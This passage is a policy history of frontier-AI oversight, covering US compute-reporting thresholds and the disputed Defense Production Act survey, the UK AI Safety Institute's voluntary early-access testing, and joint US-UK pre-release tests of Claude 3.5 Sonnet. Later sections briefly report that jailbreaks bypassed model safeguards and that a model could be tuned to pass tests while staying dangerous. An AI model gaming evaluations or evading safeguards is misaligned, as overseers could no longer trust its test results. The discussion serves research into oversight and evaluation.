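These changes left many leading models under the American threshold. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. It estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so most of these models stayed below about 6 × 10^25. They included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the interim threshold alone would not have entitled the government to a report on either. Grok-3, the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26, came out in February 2025, about a month after President Trump revoked the order.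 Companies would have had to report training runs of that size while still planning them, so the duty could have produced information before any such model was public.

It is also not always clear which operations count. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that went into the large one. The order did not settle this, and the answer could easily determine whether a company had to report.

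A low threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. Casper and colleagues think this is tolerable when the only duty is to report. The American threshold was high, at nearly five times the compute used to train GPT-4. It was suited to alerting officials to a jump in scale, but not to finding every model that could do harm.

### How many models now exceed 10^26

Epoch AI's latest published list of the largest models has no entries after mid-2025. It includes 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in European law. Two of them are above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 may be below 10^26. Elsewhere, Epoch AI names Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known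 training run, which brings the number of models above 10^26 to three at most.

Developers often keep these numbers secret, so outsiders infer them from chips, costs or test scores. Epoch AI warns that its speculative estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Its list gives 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, while the forum comment about Kimi K2 implies 3 × 10^26 or more, so outsiders don't know whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold. A reporting duty would require OpenAI, which does know, to tell officials.

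The number in December 2026 is almost certainly well above three. Sexton wrote in May that only a handful of models were believed to have crossed 10^26, but he was relying on Epoch AI's work from 2025. The forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27, thirteen times the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above 10^26 at two in April 2025, with a warning that it might grow quickly. That spring, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

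Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with many more models or keep raising the threshold. But a threshold that rises to keep the list short will leave out more and more models as capable as the ones that worried Biden's officials in 2023. Even if methods improve only threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need less than 4 × 10^24 three years later.

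## What the American duty collected, and the dispute over its legal basis

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted the government to learn from the answers about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, according to the law firm Akin's summary of her remarks at Stanford University, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

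Thea D. Rozman-Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for the survey, told a House subcommittee in May 2024 that it asked developers how they were building advanced models and what they were doing to keep them safe and secure (Rozman-Kendler, 2024, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*). The department planned to use the answers to develop safety and security standards for frontier models, which it hoped would make businesses and the government more willing to adopt AI.

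BIS had conducted about 150 industry surveys over the previous 38 years, on subjects from semiconductors to footwear, and at least one led to new rules. When counterfeit parts began causing military systems to fail, BIS studied the electronics trade and released its findings in 2010. The Senate then held hearings, and the government changed how it buys and tests electronics. But BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a review of the legal powers the federal government could use without new legislation.

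### The draft rule of September 2024

By September BIS was calling the January survey a pilot and proposing a permanent system. On 11 September it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, and took comments for a month.

Under the draft, a company would email BIS four times a year, by the 15th of January, April, July and October. It would list current training runs above 10^26 operations, current acquisitions or construction of clusters above the threshold, and any of these planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions on the subjects in Biden's order, including security and red-teaming results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

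Because each notice covered the next six months and notices were due every three months, BIS would normally hear of a planned run twice before it began. A late decision would give officials less warning. If a company decided in May to start training on 1 August, it would first tell BIS in its July notice. Even if BIS sent its questions on 15 July, the draft would have let the company start training on schedule and answer as late as 14 August, two weeks into the run.

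A company that had reported once and had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this to BIS in each of the next seven quarters. After a report in April 2025, for example, it would have had to keep writing until January 2027. Because officials would have known whose email was missing, it would have been harder for a company to drop out of the system unnoticed.

BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The expense would have been negligible for companies that could afford to train such models, although the estimate leaves out any harm from handing over trade secrets.

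The draft also changed some of the terms in Biden's order:

| Subject | Biden's interim terms | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a cluster's machines | A single data centre | Any number of sites, if fast links join them |
| Speed of the links | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Computing speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | The same, "without sparsity" |
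| Who reports on models | Companies | Any US person or organisation, including universities |
| Biological models above 10^23 operations | Included | Left to a separate survey |

The draft's most important change was to drop the single-site condition. Under Biden's terms, an owner could have spread its chips over neighbouring data centres and reported none of them, even if it used them together to train one model. The draft would have counted them as one cluster if their connections were fast enough. But it also raised the required speed, which narrowed the reporting duty because sites joined by slower links would still have counted separately.

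The words "without sparsity" concern how owners calculate a cluster's speed. Chip makers often advertise a higher speed that a chip can reach only by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) used such a figure for Nvidia's H100 and concluded that about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold at 16-bit precision. Without sparsity the chip is half as fast, so about 100,000 would be needed. Like Biden's order, the draft did not specify a precision.

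BIS settled two questions about counting training compute. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third would count as two operations, and the total would include both the main training run and fine-tuning. Including fine-tuning became more important as developers moved more of their compute into post-training.

The draft relied entirely on what companies wrote to BIS, although the DPA also lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the U.S. Code's text of section 705, sets a penalty of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both for anyone who wilfully fails to comply. The fine is trivial next to the cost of a frontier model, so the deterrent would have been the threat of prison. But prosecutors would first have needed to learn that a report was false, and the draft included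 no routine way to check.

Few companies would have had to report at first. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the model threshold was higher than the compute used for "all or virtually all models in use". The White House had intended roughly this. According to Morrison Foerster, *Time* magazine cited a Biden official as saying that the threshold would exclude current models but probably cover the next generation.

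### What outsiders can know of the results

In October 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that companies had reported their red-teaming results, the powerful models they planned to train, and which of their clusters were large enough to train such models. The statement did not give the number of companies, name any model, or describe any decision that officials had based on a report.

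It is somewhat puzzling that companies had any test results to send. If the threshold was above virtually every model in use, the results probably came from models still in development or from smaller models that BIS asked about anyway. Results from unreleased models would have given officials early warning, and results from smaller models would have shown them abilities they would have missed by relying on the threshold alone.

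BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies is also odd, because the agency should have had a better idea of the number more than seven months after sending a mandatory survey. For its remark about models in use, it cited the public estimates by Rahman and colleagues rather than survey answers. Perhaps it had learned little about this from the survey, or perhaps it wanted to avoid publishing a figure that would help people work out who had reported.

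The DPA gives officials strong reasons for such caution. If a company asks them to treat its information as confidential, they may not disclose it unless the president finds that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted under the draft rule as confidential.

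This protection makes it less risky for companies to be candid, and it protects commercial secrets, as Kolt and colleagues had recommended. They had also proposed sharing information about risks with independent experts and other developers, but neither the survey nor the draft rule provided for sharing it with either group.

Outsiders therefore know that BIS asked and, in broad terms, what kinds of information it received. They cannot judge from the public record whether the answers were complete, whether any test revealed a serious danger, or whether officials understood what they received. Even with confidentiality, BIS could in principle have published a general summary on AI, as it published its findings on counterfeit electronics in 2010. But with so few companies, even a summary might have exposed one of them.

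Officials gave some idea of how they meant to use the reports. Rozman-Kendler expected the survey to inform standards. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release for the draft rule, Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the rule would help officials understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. These stated aims do not show that a report ever changed a decision.

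### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Lawyers asked from the beginning whether the president could legally demand this information. Biden's order invoked the DPA without naming a provision, and BIS relied on section 705, which lets the president require reports from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defence.

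Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of their inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was probably easy to meet, because developers kept so much information to themselves.

Much of the dispute was about what counts as national defence. The Act's definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has broadened the definition since 1950, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical* notes, so the law now covers much more than weapons and industrial materials.

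BIS defended its draft rule mainly on military grounds. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know which companies were building such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use. It might then decide to stimulate the development of certain kinds. BIS also wanted the results of tests for dangerous abilities, so that the defence industry could prepare for enemies who used the models. Lawyers at Covington suggested on the firm's blog, Inside Government Contracts, that BIS emphasised defence because its authority came from the DPA.

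Critics thought the military purpose was a pretext. In June 2024 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told Raimondo that the DPA was for securing munitions in wartime and that the companies concerned had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo conceded that AI was "not tanks and missiles", but grouped it with semiconductors, satellites and drones as modern technology. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) reports the exchange and objects that the government uses the DPA to remedy shortages, and that there was no shortage of AI.

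Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes the critics' case more fully for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad, but points out that the president may use it only to enforce or administer the rest of the Act, whose purpose is to secure the supply of critical goods. AI companies were thriving, and Mehra argues that Biden's demands seemed designed to inform future regulation of the industry. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, had made a similar complaint at a House hearing in March 2024, arguing that the order would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production (Washington Times, 2024).

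The text of the law supports the government on some of these points. Section 705 does not require a war, an emergency or a shortage, and BIS had used it in peacetime for decades. A study of whether an industry can support the national defence could reasonably include the most capable AI models, especially when the questions concern biological weapons and hacking. Mehra also links the reporting duty to concerns such as discrimination and the displacement of workers, but these appear in the order's general statements of purpose. The tests listed in section 4.2 were about dangers much closer to national security.

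The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar view in 2024, calling the main public arguments against the duty "legally dubious". But it found the duty unusual because earlier surveys had described an industry at one moment, whereas Biden wanted reports indefinitely. The Institute also noted that President George H. W. Bush had objected in 1992 to using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from American companies. That objection is weaker than it might seem, because Congress added industry studies to the section in 2003.

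The permanent system was therefore harder to defend than the survey. The DPA does provide for regular data collection on the side deals that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons, but Congress wrote a separate section requiring those annual reports and had written none for AI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that governing frontier models through this part of the DPA conflicted with the marginal role Congress had intended for it. The officials' own words also helped the critics. Rozman-Kendler had told Congress that the survey would help develop safety standards for AI companies, which sounds more like preparation for regulation than a study of military supply.

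Mehra thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive a power of great economic or political significance unless the law is clear. BIS could have replied that 5,000 hours of paperwork is not a major economic burden. Mehra expected much larger costs, including delayed products and investments in compliance. The draft seems unlikely to have delayed products directly, since it let companies train and release models without waiting for BIS, though some might have held back while they dealt with the bureau's questions.

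Even Mehra thought a president could lawfully use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security weaknesses, if the order addressed specific foreign threats and showed a concrete link to defence needs. BIS had tried to show such a link in its draft rule, so the two sides disagreed more about what the government could ask AI companies, and for how long, than about whether it could question them.

No court seems to have settled the matter. The Institute for Law & AI knew of no legal challenge to the duty in the summer of 2024. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity Foundation had sued the Commerce Department that January, but it sought records about why the administration had used the DPA, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). Winning would not have removed the duty. In October 2024 the foundation also asked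 BIS to withdraw the draft rule, arguing in part that the reporting would be indefinite and would put companies' secrets at risk.

### The end of the duty

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation removed the instruction on which BIS had based the survey and the draft rule.

BIS never put the draft rule into force. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as a proposal in November 2024. BIS had planned to add the rule to its survey regulations as section 702.7, but in June 2026 those regulations still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal rules. BIS does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal, but without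 a final rule, companies had no duty to send the quarterly notices.

The quarterly system therefore never produced a report. The government had received one round of survey answers, plus whatever companies added before the order ended. Without a second year of reports, it could not use the system to track how training plans turned into models or how test results changed between generations. This is a serious loss for a policy meant to reduce uncertainty, because a single survey of a fast-moving industry soon goes out of date.

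Trump's revocation left section 705 untouched, and Biden's use of it may affect later disputes about AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the 2023 order makes it harder for a company to claim that the law does not cover AI at all. But Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Act, which lets the president direct what companies supply and to whom. Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty "overreach", Rozenshtein notes, and Title I is a far more coercive power.

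## The British promise of early access, 2023 and 2024

Biden's order let American officials demand information from AI companies, but section 4.2 gave them no way to test a model themselves. British officials, by contrast, had a promise from June 2023 that they could examine leading models early, but no law to enforce it. Over the following year, ministers, officials and outsiders described the promise differently, and by spring 2024 people disagreed about whether companies had kept it.

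### "Early or priority access"

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement, published as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), described a discussion of how to develop AI safely. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by moving from the economy to the dangers of AI, and got each of them to agree to let a British task force test their latest models before release.

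Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced on 12 June that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access suggests a model that the public does not have yet, but a company could also meet this commitment by giving priority access to a model already on sale. Sunak said the purpose was to build better evaluations and to understand the opportunities and risks of AI. He did not suggest that the government would have a say in releases. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

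British officials had negotiated the wording of the promise with the companies but not the technical details, so they did not know what early access would involve. They first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them study a model's inner workings. The companies refused because other governments would then ask for the weights too. Officials soon realised that they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, so they dropped the request. TIME reports that they privately called the request a mistake.

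### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In his closing speech (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between companies and like-minded governments to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reports that he spoke of monitoring models during training as well.

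The published text is much weaker and contains no promise by any company to give Britain a model before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, the host's unsigned summary of a meeting. It lists ten company names, or nine companies if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. They and the governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments made most of the specific undertakings. They planned to invest in testing, develop shared standards and tell one another their results. Developers accepted a responsibility to carry out safety testing, which a company could meet with its own tests.

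The statement also refers to governments overseeing outside tests of models "developed within their countries". Eight of the nine companies were American and the ninth, Mistral, was French. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. A company that wanted to deal only with Washington could therefore find some support in this wording.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described a firmer agreement to MPs six days later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 8 November, he said that the companies would work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether developers had agreed to full access, Clifford referred her to the summit statement. He said it showed that they had agreed to give enough access for such tests, but the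 statement contains no sentence saying so. Clifford said all nine companies had "signed up", but acknowledged that the agreement was not binding and that in theory they could walk away the next day.

| Account | Companies | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, June 2023 | Three | Give early or priority access for research and safety |
| UK government, summit statement | Nine | Collaborate with governments on testing the next generation of models |
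| Sunak, closing speech | Those at the session | Work on testing before release, and deepen Britain's existing access |
| Clifford to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Nine | Work with governments on tests for extreme risks before release |

The companies do not appear to have signed anything public. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press release from the last day of the summit, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Meta's Nick Clegg all welcomed the institute, but none promised access to a particular model or at a particular time. More precise terms may exist in private contracts. Five months after Sunak announced the deal in his June speech, Clifford told MPs that Britain was still negotiating "very complex documents" on access with the three companies involved.

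### An institute to "minimise surprise"

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the summit to minimise surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This mission is almost a description of the information problem. In its founding paper, the UK government said the institute was "not a regulator", would not determine government regulation and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute would also not declare any system safe, because tests might miss what a model can do.

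The government planned tests in four areas: abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might let a model escape human control. Ministers wanted the state to do this work mainly because companies were under commercial pressure to release models quickly, and because only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some threats to national security. Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding at that level until the end of the decade. TIME put the institute's budget at about ten times that of its American counterpart.

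In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) of 13 December, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained why the government had chosen testing over a law. She said that no country fully understood the risks, and that Britain would gather information before it "lurch[ed] to legislate". She added that a law takes about a year to pass in Britain, while the next generation of models would arrive within six months. A voluntary agreement could start at once, but that advantage depends on companies actually handing over those models.

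### The dispute over compliance

In April 2024 the news outlet Politico reported that most of the companies had not given UK AISI early access to their models. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had done so. The newsletter named only one release, Anthropic's Claude 3. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Three years earlier, Clark and Whittlestone had urged governments to build up their own ability to test AI.

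Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. People at the companies also worried that testing might leak their trade secrets or delay their releases.

The Center for AI Safety took the story as a strong sign that companies would not keep safety promises that conflicted with their business. Readers replied that nobody had produced the text of such a promise. One reader concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement, and that the companies had broken its spirit without breaking any written commitment. This seems about right based on the public documents, though outsiders cannot check the private contracts. The companies quoted in the story did not deny having made a commitment, which suggests that there was one in some form.

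One online commentator wrote that people at UK AISI and at one of the companies had privately called the Politico story very wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. They could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves only a little weight.

The institute, which took the name AI Security Institute in 2025, responded in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies since Bletchley. He did not name the model or the companies, or say that every company had given access.

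Later reporting suggests the model was Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told TIME that the institute had tested it before its release, and two of them said the test found no significant new risks. TIME's *Jade Leung*, a 2024 profile of the institute's chief technology officer, reported two completed pre-release tests, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June. The other was probably the Gemini test. If so, the institute had completed only one such test by April 2024, on a Google model, and Politico was right about the tests that had taken place. The private denials could also be true if other companies had begun to share models but the institute had not finished testing them.

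MPs also could not establish whether developers had refused the institute access. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any that had. Rowe's *MPs on AI* states that developers refused access and breached the summit agreement, but UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* says the committee was concerned at "suggestions" that the institute had been unable to get access.

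### The count of 16 models

In November 2024 Jade Leung and the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, published *Our First Year*, a review of the institute's work. It reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models. The institute also tests publicly available models, for which it doesn't need a company's early cooperation, so companies may not have submitted all 16 for inspection.

The public record only partly shows which of the 16 models the AI Safety Institute tested before launch and which it tested after. TIME reported that at least three, a little under a fifth of the total, were frontier models tested before launch, and named Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute had also published results for four models from major companies that were already public. If these two groups do not overlap, the published accounts do not give the timing for the other nine. Some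 of those may also have been tested early, since the institute wrote of "several" tests before deployment without giving a number.

The total also combines tests of very different depth. Ilott and Leung describe automated tests that put hundreds of questions to a model, red-teaming by experts on particular threats, and studies of whether people complete harmful tasks better with a model's help. They do not break down the 16 by method, so one might have received a quick set of questions and another a long investigation.

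Testing models that were already public could still help officials judge how well companies' safeguards worked. In April 2024 the institute found that even basic "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, worked on the models it tested. But the public already had these models, so the finding came too late to inform decisions about releasing them.

Later figures also do not separate tests done before deployment from those done after. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, junior technology minister Narayan (2025) said that the institute had tested more than 30 models and described its work as covering models both before and after deployment.

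### Why testing before release was difficult

Testing delays a model's release, and companies would rather be selling it. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had no serious rival in chatbots when it tested GPT-4, but he expected much more pressure to release its successor early. A short testing period also limits which tests the institute can run. Automated questions can be run quickly, but a study with human volunteers needs recruitment, supervision and enough time for people to attempt difficult tasks.

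Developers also keep changing a model until release, and sometimes afterwards. The institute may test a version that nobody will use if it starts early, but waiting for the final version leaves it little time to report a problem.

The form of access was another difficulty. Clifford's principle was that officials should be able to use a model in every way that the public would. If a company planned to sell access to a chatbot, officials could test the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, officials should be able to fine-tune it too, and if the company planned to publish the weights, officials needed the whole model. This is a sensible rule for predicting what customers might do, but it doesn't cover people who might steal the model or the company's own staff.

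Because the testers used the companies' computers, the companies could also see their questions. Some researchers feared that a company might then adjust its model to pass the tests while it remained dangerous in other ways. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can plan advanced experiments with one can do so with the other.

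With this compromise, the state lost some of the advantage that ministers had claimed for it. Officials could not put the most sensitive questions directly to the model, though they could still use secret knowledge to choose revealing substitutes.

Even good access through a chat interface leaves out a lot. Irving said some of the experiments needed to rule out dangers could only take place inside the companies. He would ask for the weights again if the institute built a team that could use them. As late as May 2026, companies did not tell the institute's researchers how they trained their top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mulani and Whittlestone had wanted companies to report this information alongside early access, but neither country combined the two in 2023.

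Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to know whether the arrangement was working. A company may not want rivals to learn that a new model exists, and some test results would be useful to terrorists. These are good reasons to withhold details, but secrecy also protects a company that refuses access. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported in May 2024 that the institute would not say publicly which companies' models it had tested. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given early access to their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government does not give a running commentary.

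The most serious gap was that the summit statement set out no procedure for what would happen after a bad result. The institute could warn the company and tell ministers, but it could not delay a release. It often did not publish whether a company had acted on its findings, so outsiders cannot work out how often a warning led to a change. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute was developing "capability thresholds", levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and might trigger stricter regulation. Enforcing such a threshold would still require a law or the company's consent.

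Some critics doubted that tests at this stage would be enough, even with full cooperation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the campaign group PauseAI called the Bletchley agreement a step in the right direction but warned that a model might leak or cause harm inside the company before release, and that users could add dangerous abilities afterwards.

### The argument over voluntary testing

The fullest criticism in 2024 came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society. Its *Safety first?* (2024) drew on interviews with dozens of people in industry, academia and civil society. It repeated the report that three of four major developers had withheld early access, but it also raised further objections.

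A developer can train a model on the questions in a test, or choose tests that the model will pass. A small change to a model can also undo its safeguards, so a company might let officials test one version and sell another, which the Ada Lovelace Institute called a "bait-and-switch". Much of the danger also depends on the setting in which a model is used, so a general test of GPT-4 reveals little about whether an app built on it is safe for its users.

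The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the arrangement to a drug company setting the standards for its own trials, with a regulator that could not refuse approval. It wanted a law that would give UK AISI and other regulators access to models, training data and documentation, along with the power to block releases. Companies would have to comply if they wanted to sell in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. The Institute thought such a system might cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry fees could help pay for it.

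Testing can be useful even when a government has no power to block a release. A company may fix a fault that officials point out, especially if the fault would embarrass it. Governments can also use test results to prepare hospitals, police or computer networks for a model whose release they cannot block. The criticism that testing is only meaningful with the power to block a release is therefore too broad, but it fully applies where a company has a commercial reason to ignore a warning.

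UK AISI argued for measuring risks before regulating. In its May 2024 report, Hogarth wrote that premature or very broad regulation could damage innovation, and that policymakers needed evidence about the risks. Ilott and Leung wrote that test results gave governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". The voluntary approach got the institute working quickly. It had tested a model before release within months of the summit, and by the end of 2024 it had run pre-release tests on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies in Sunak's original announcement. It carried out some of these tests jointly with its American counterpart.

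But the institute's leaders did not see voluntary access as a permanent solution. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, which was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to give the institute a legal basis, which they said would help provide the "power and independence" it needed. According to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), the institute also wanted to work with more companies, and the promised legislation would make this easier.

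Donelan's point about speed supported starting with voluntary tests better than it supported staying with them. By her own estimate, a law begun in December 2023 would have been ready around the end of 2024. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, and that UK AISI already received early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Five days later, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute praised UK AISI's technical ability but objected that UK AISI still depended on the companies' cooperation.

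## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a new body inside NIST, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would let American officials test models themselves. Each company signed a memorandum that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. US AISI also planned to work with UK AISI on suggestions for making the models safer.

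These terms were clearer than those of the Bletchley Park statement. But the memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST also announced no minimum testing period and no right to delay a release. The United States had deeper access than under the reporting duty, but only while the companies agreed to it.

Within four months, the two institutes had jointly tested two models and published the results. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on 18 December. Both models are now far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *o1* ranks that model first of 86 at its release and 124th of 248 in a later ranking. The institutes'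 test scores matter today mainly as evidence of what government testers could find out.

### How the institutes tested Sonnet

In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes describe four methods: question answering, agent tasks, qualitative probing and red-teaming.

To test biology, US AISI gave Sonnet multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection on practical research tasks, such as finding the fault in a laboratory procedure. Experts with PhD-level training had answered the same questions. Sonnet did clearly worse than the experts on procedures, DNA cloning and reading scientific figures, and about as well on reading tables. It did slightly better than they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could run biology software, so testing it through chat alone would have underestimated its ability.

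In an agent task, the model works towards a goal on an isolated computer. A program sends it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done. The model proposes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of turns.

The institutes tested hacking with tasks in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 public tasks from professional-level competitions. Sonnet had ten attempts at each, and the headline score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. UK AISI used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, which made it less likely that Sonnet had seen the answers in training. Its experts rated each task by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little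 about security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

US AISI also asked Sonnet to improve nine machine-learning programs, including one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result.

| Test | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
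|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking tasks | 40 | 32.5% | 35% |
| British hacking tasks, non-expert level | 29 | 90% | 82% |
| British hacking tasks, apprentice level | 14 | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning programs | 9 | 57% | 48% |

The comparison models were the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though the institutes did not run all three on every test.

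For qualitative probing, British experts watched Sonnet retry hacking tasks it had failed and gave it hints to see how much help it needed. The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI describes a task with three weaknesses to exploit. Sonnet reliably found two but could not complete the core of the attack, even with hints. On another task, the experts gave it the right strategy and part of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. An official could learn more from this than from a percentage, because it showed that Sonnet often had sound ideas but failed to carry them out.

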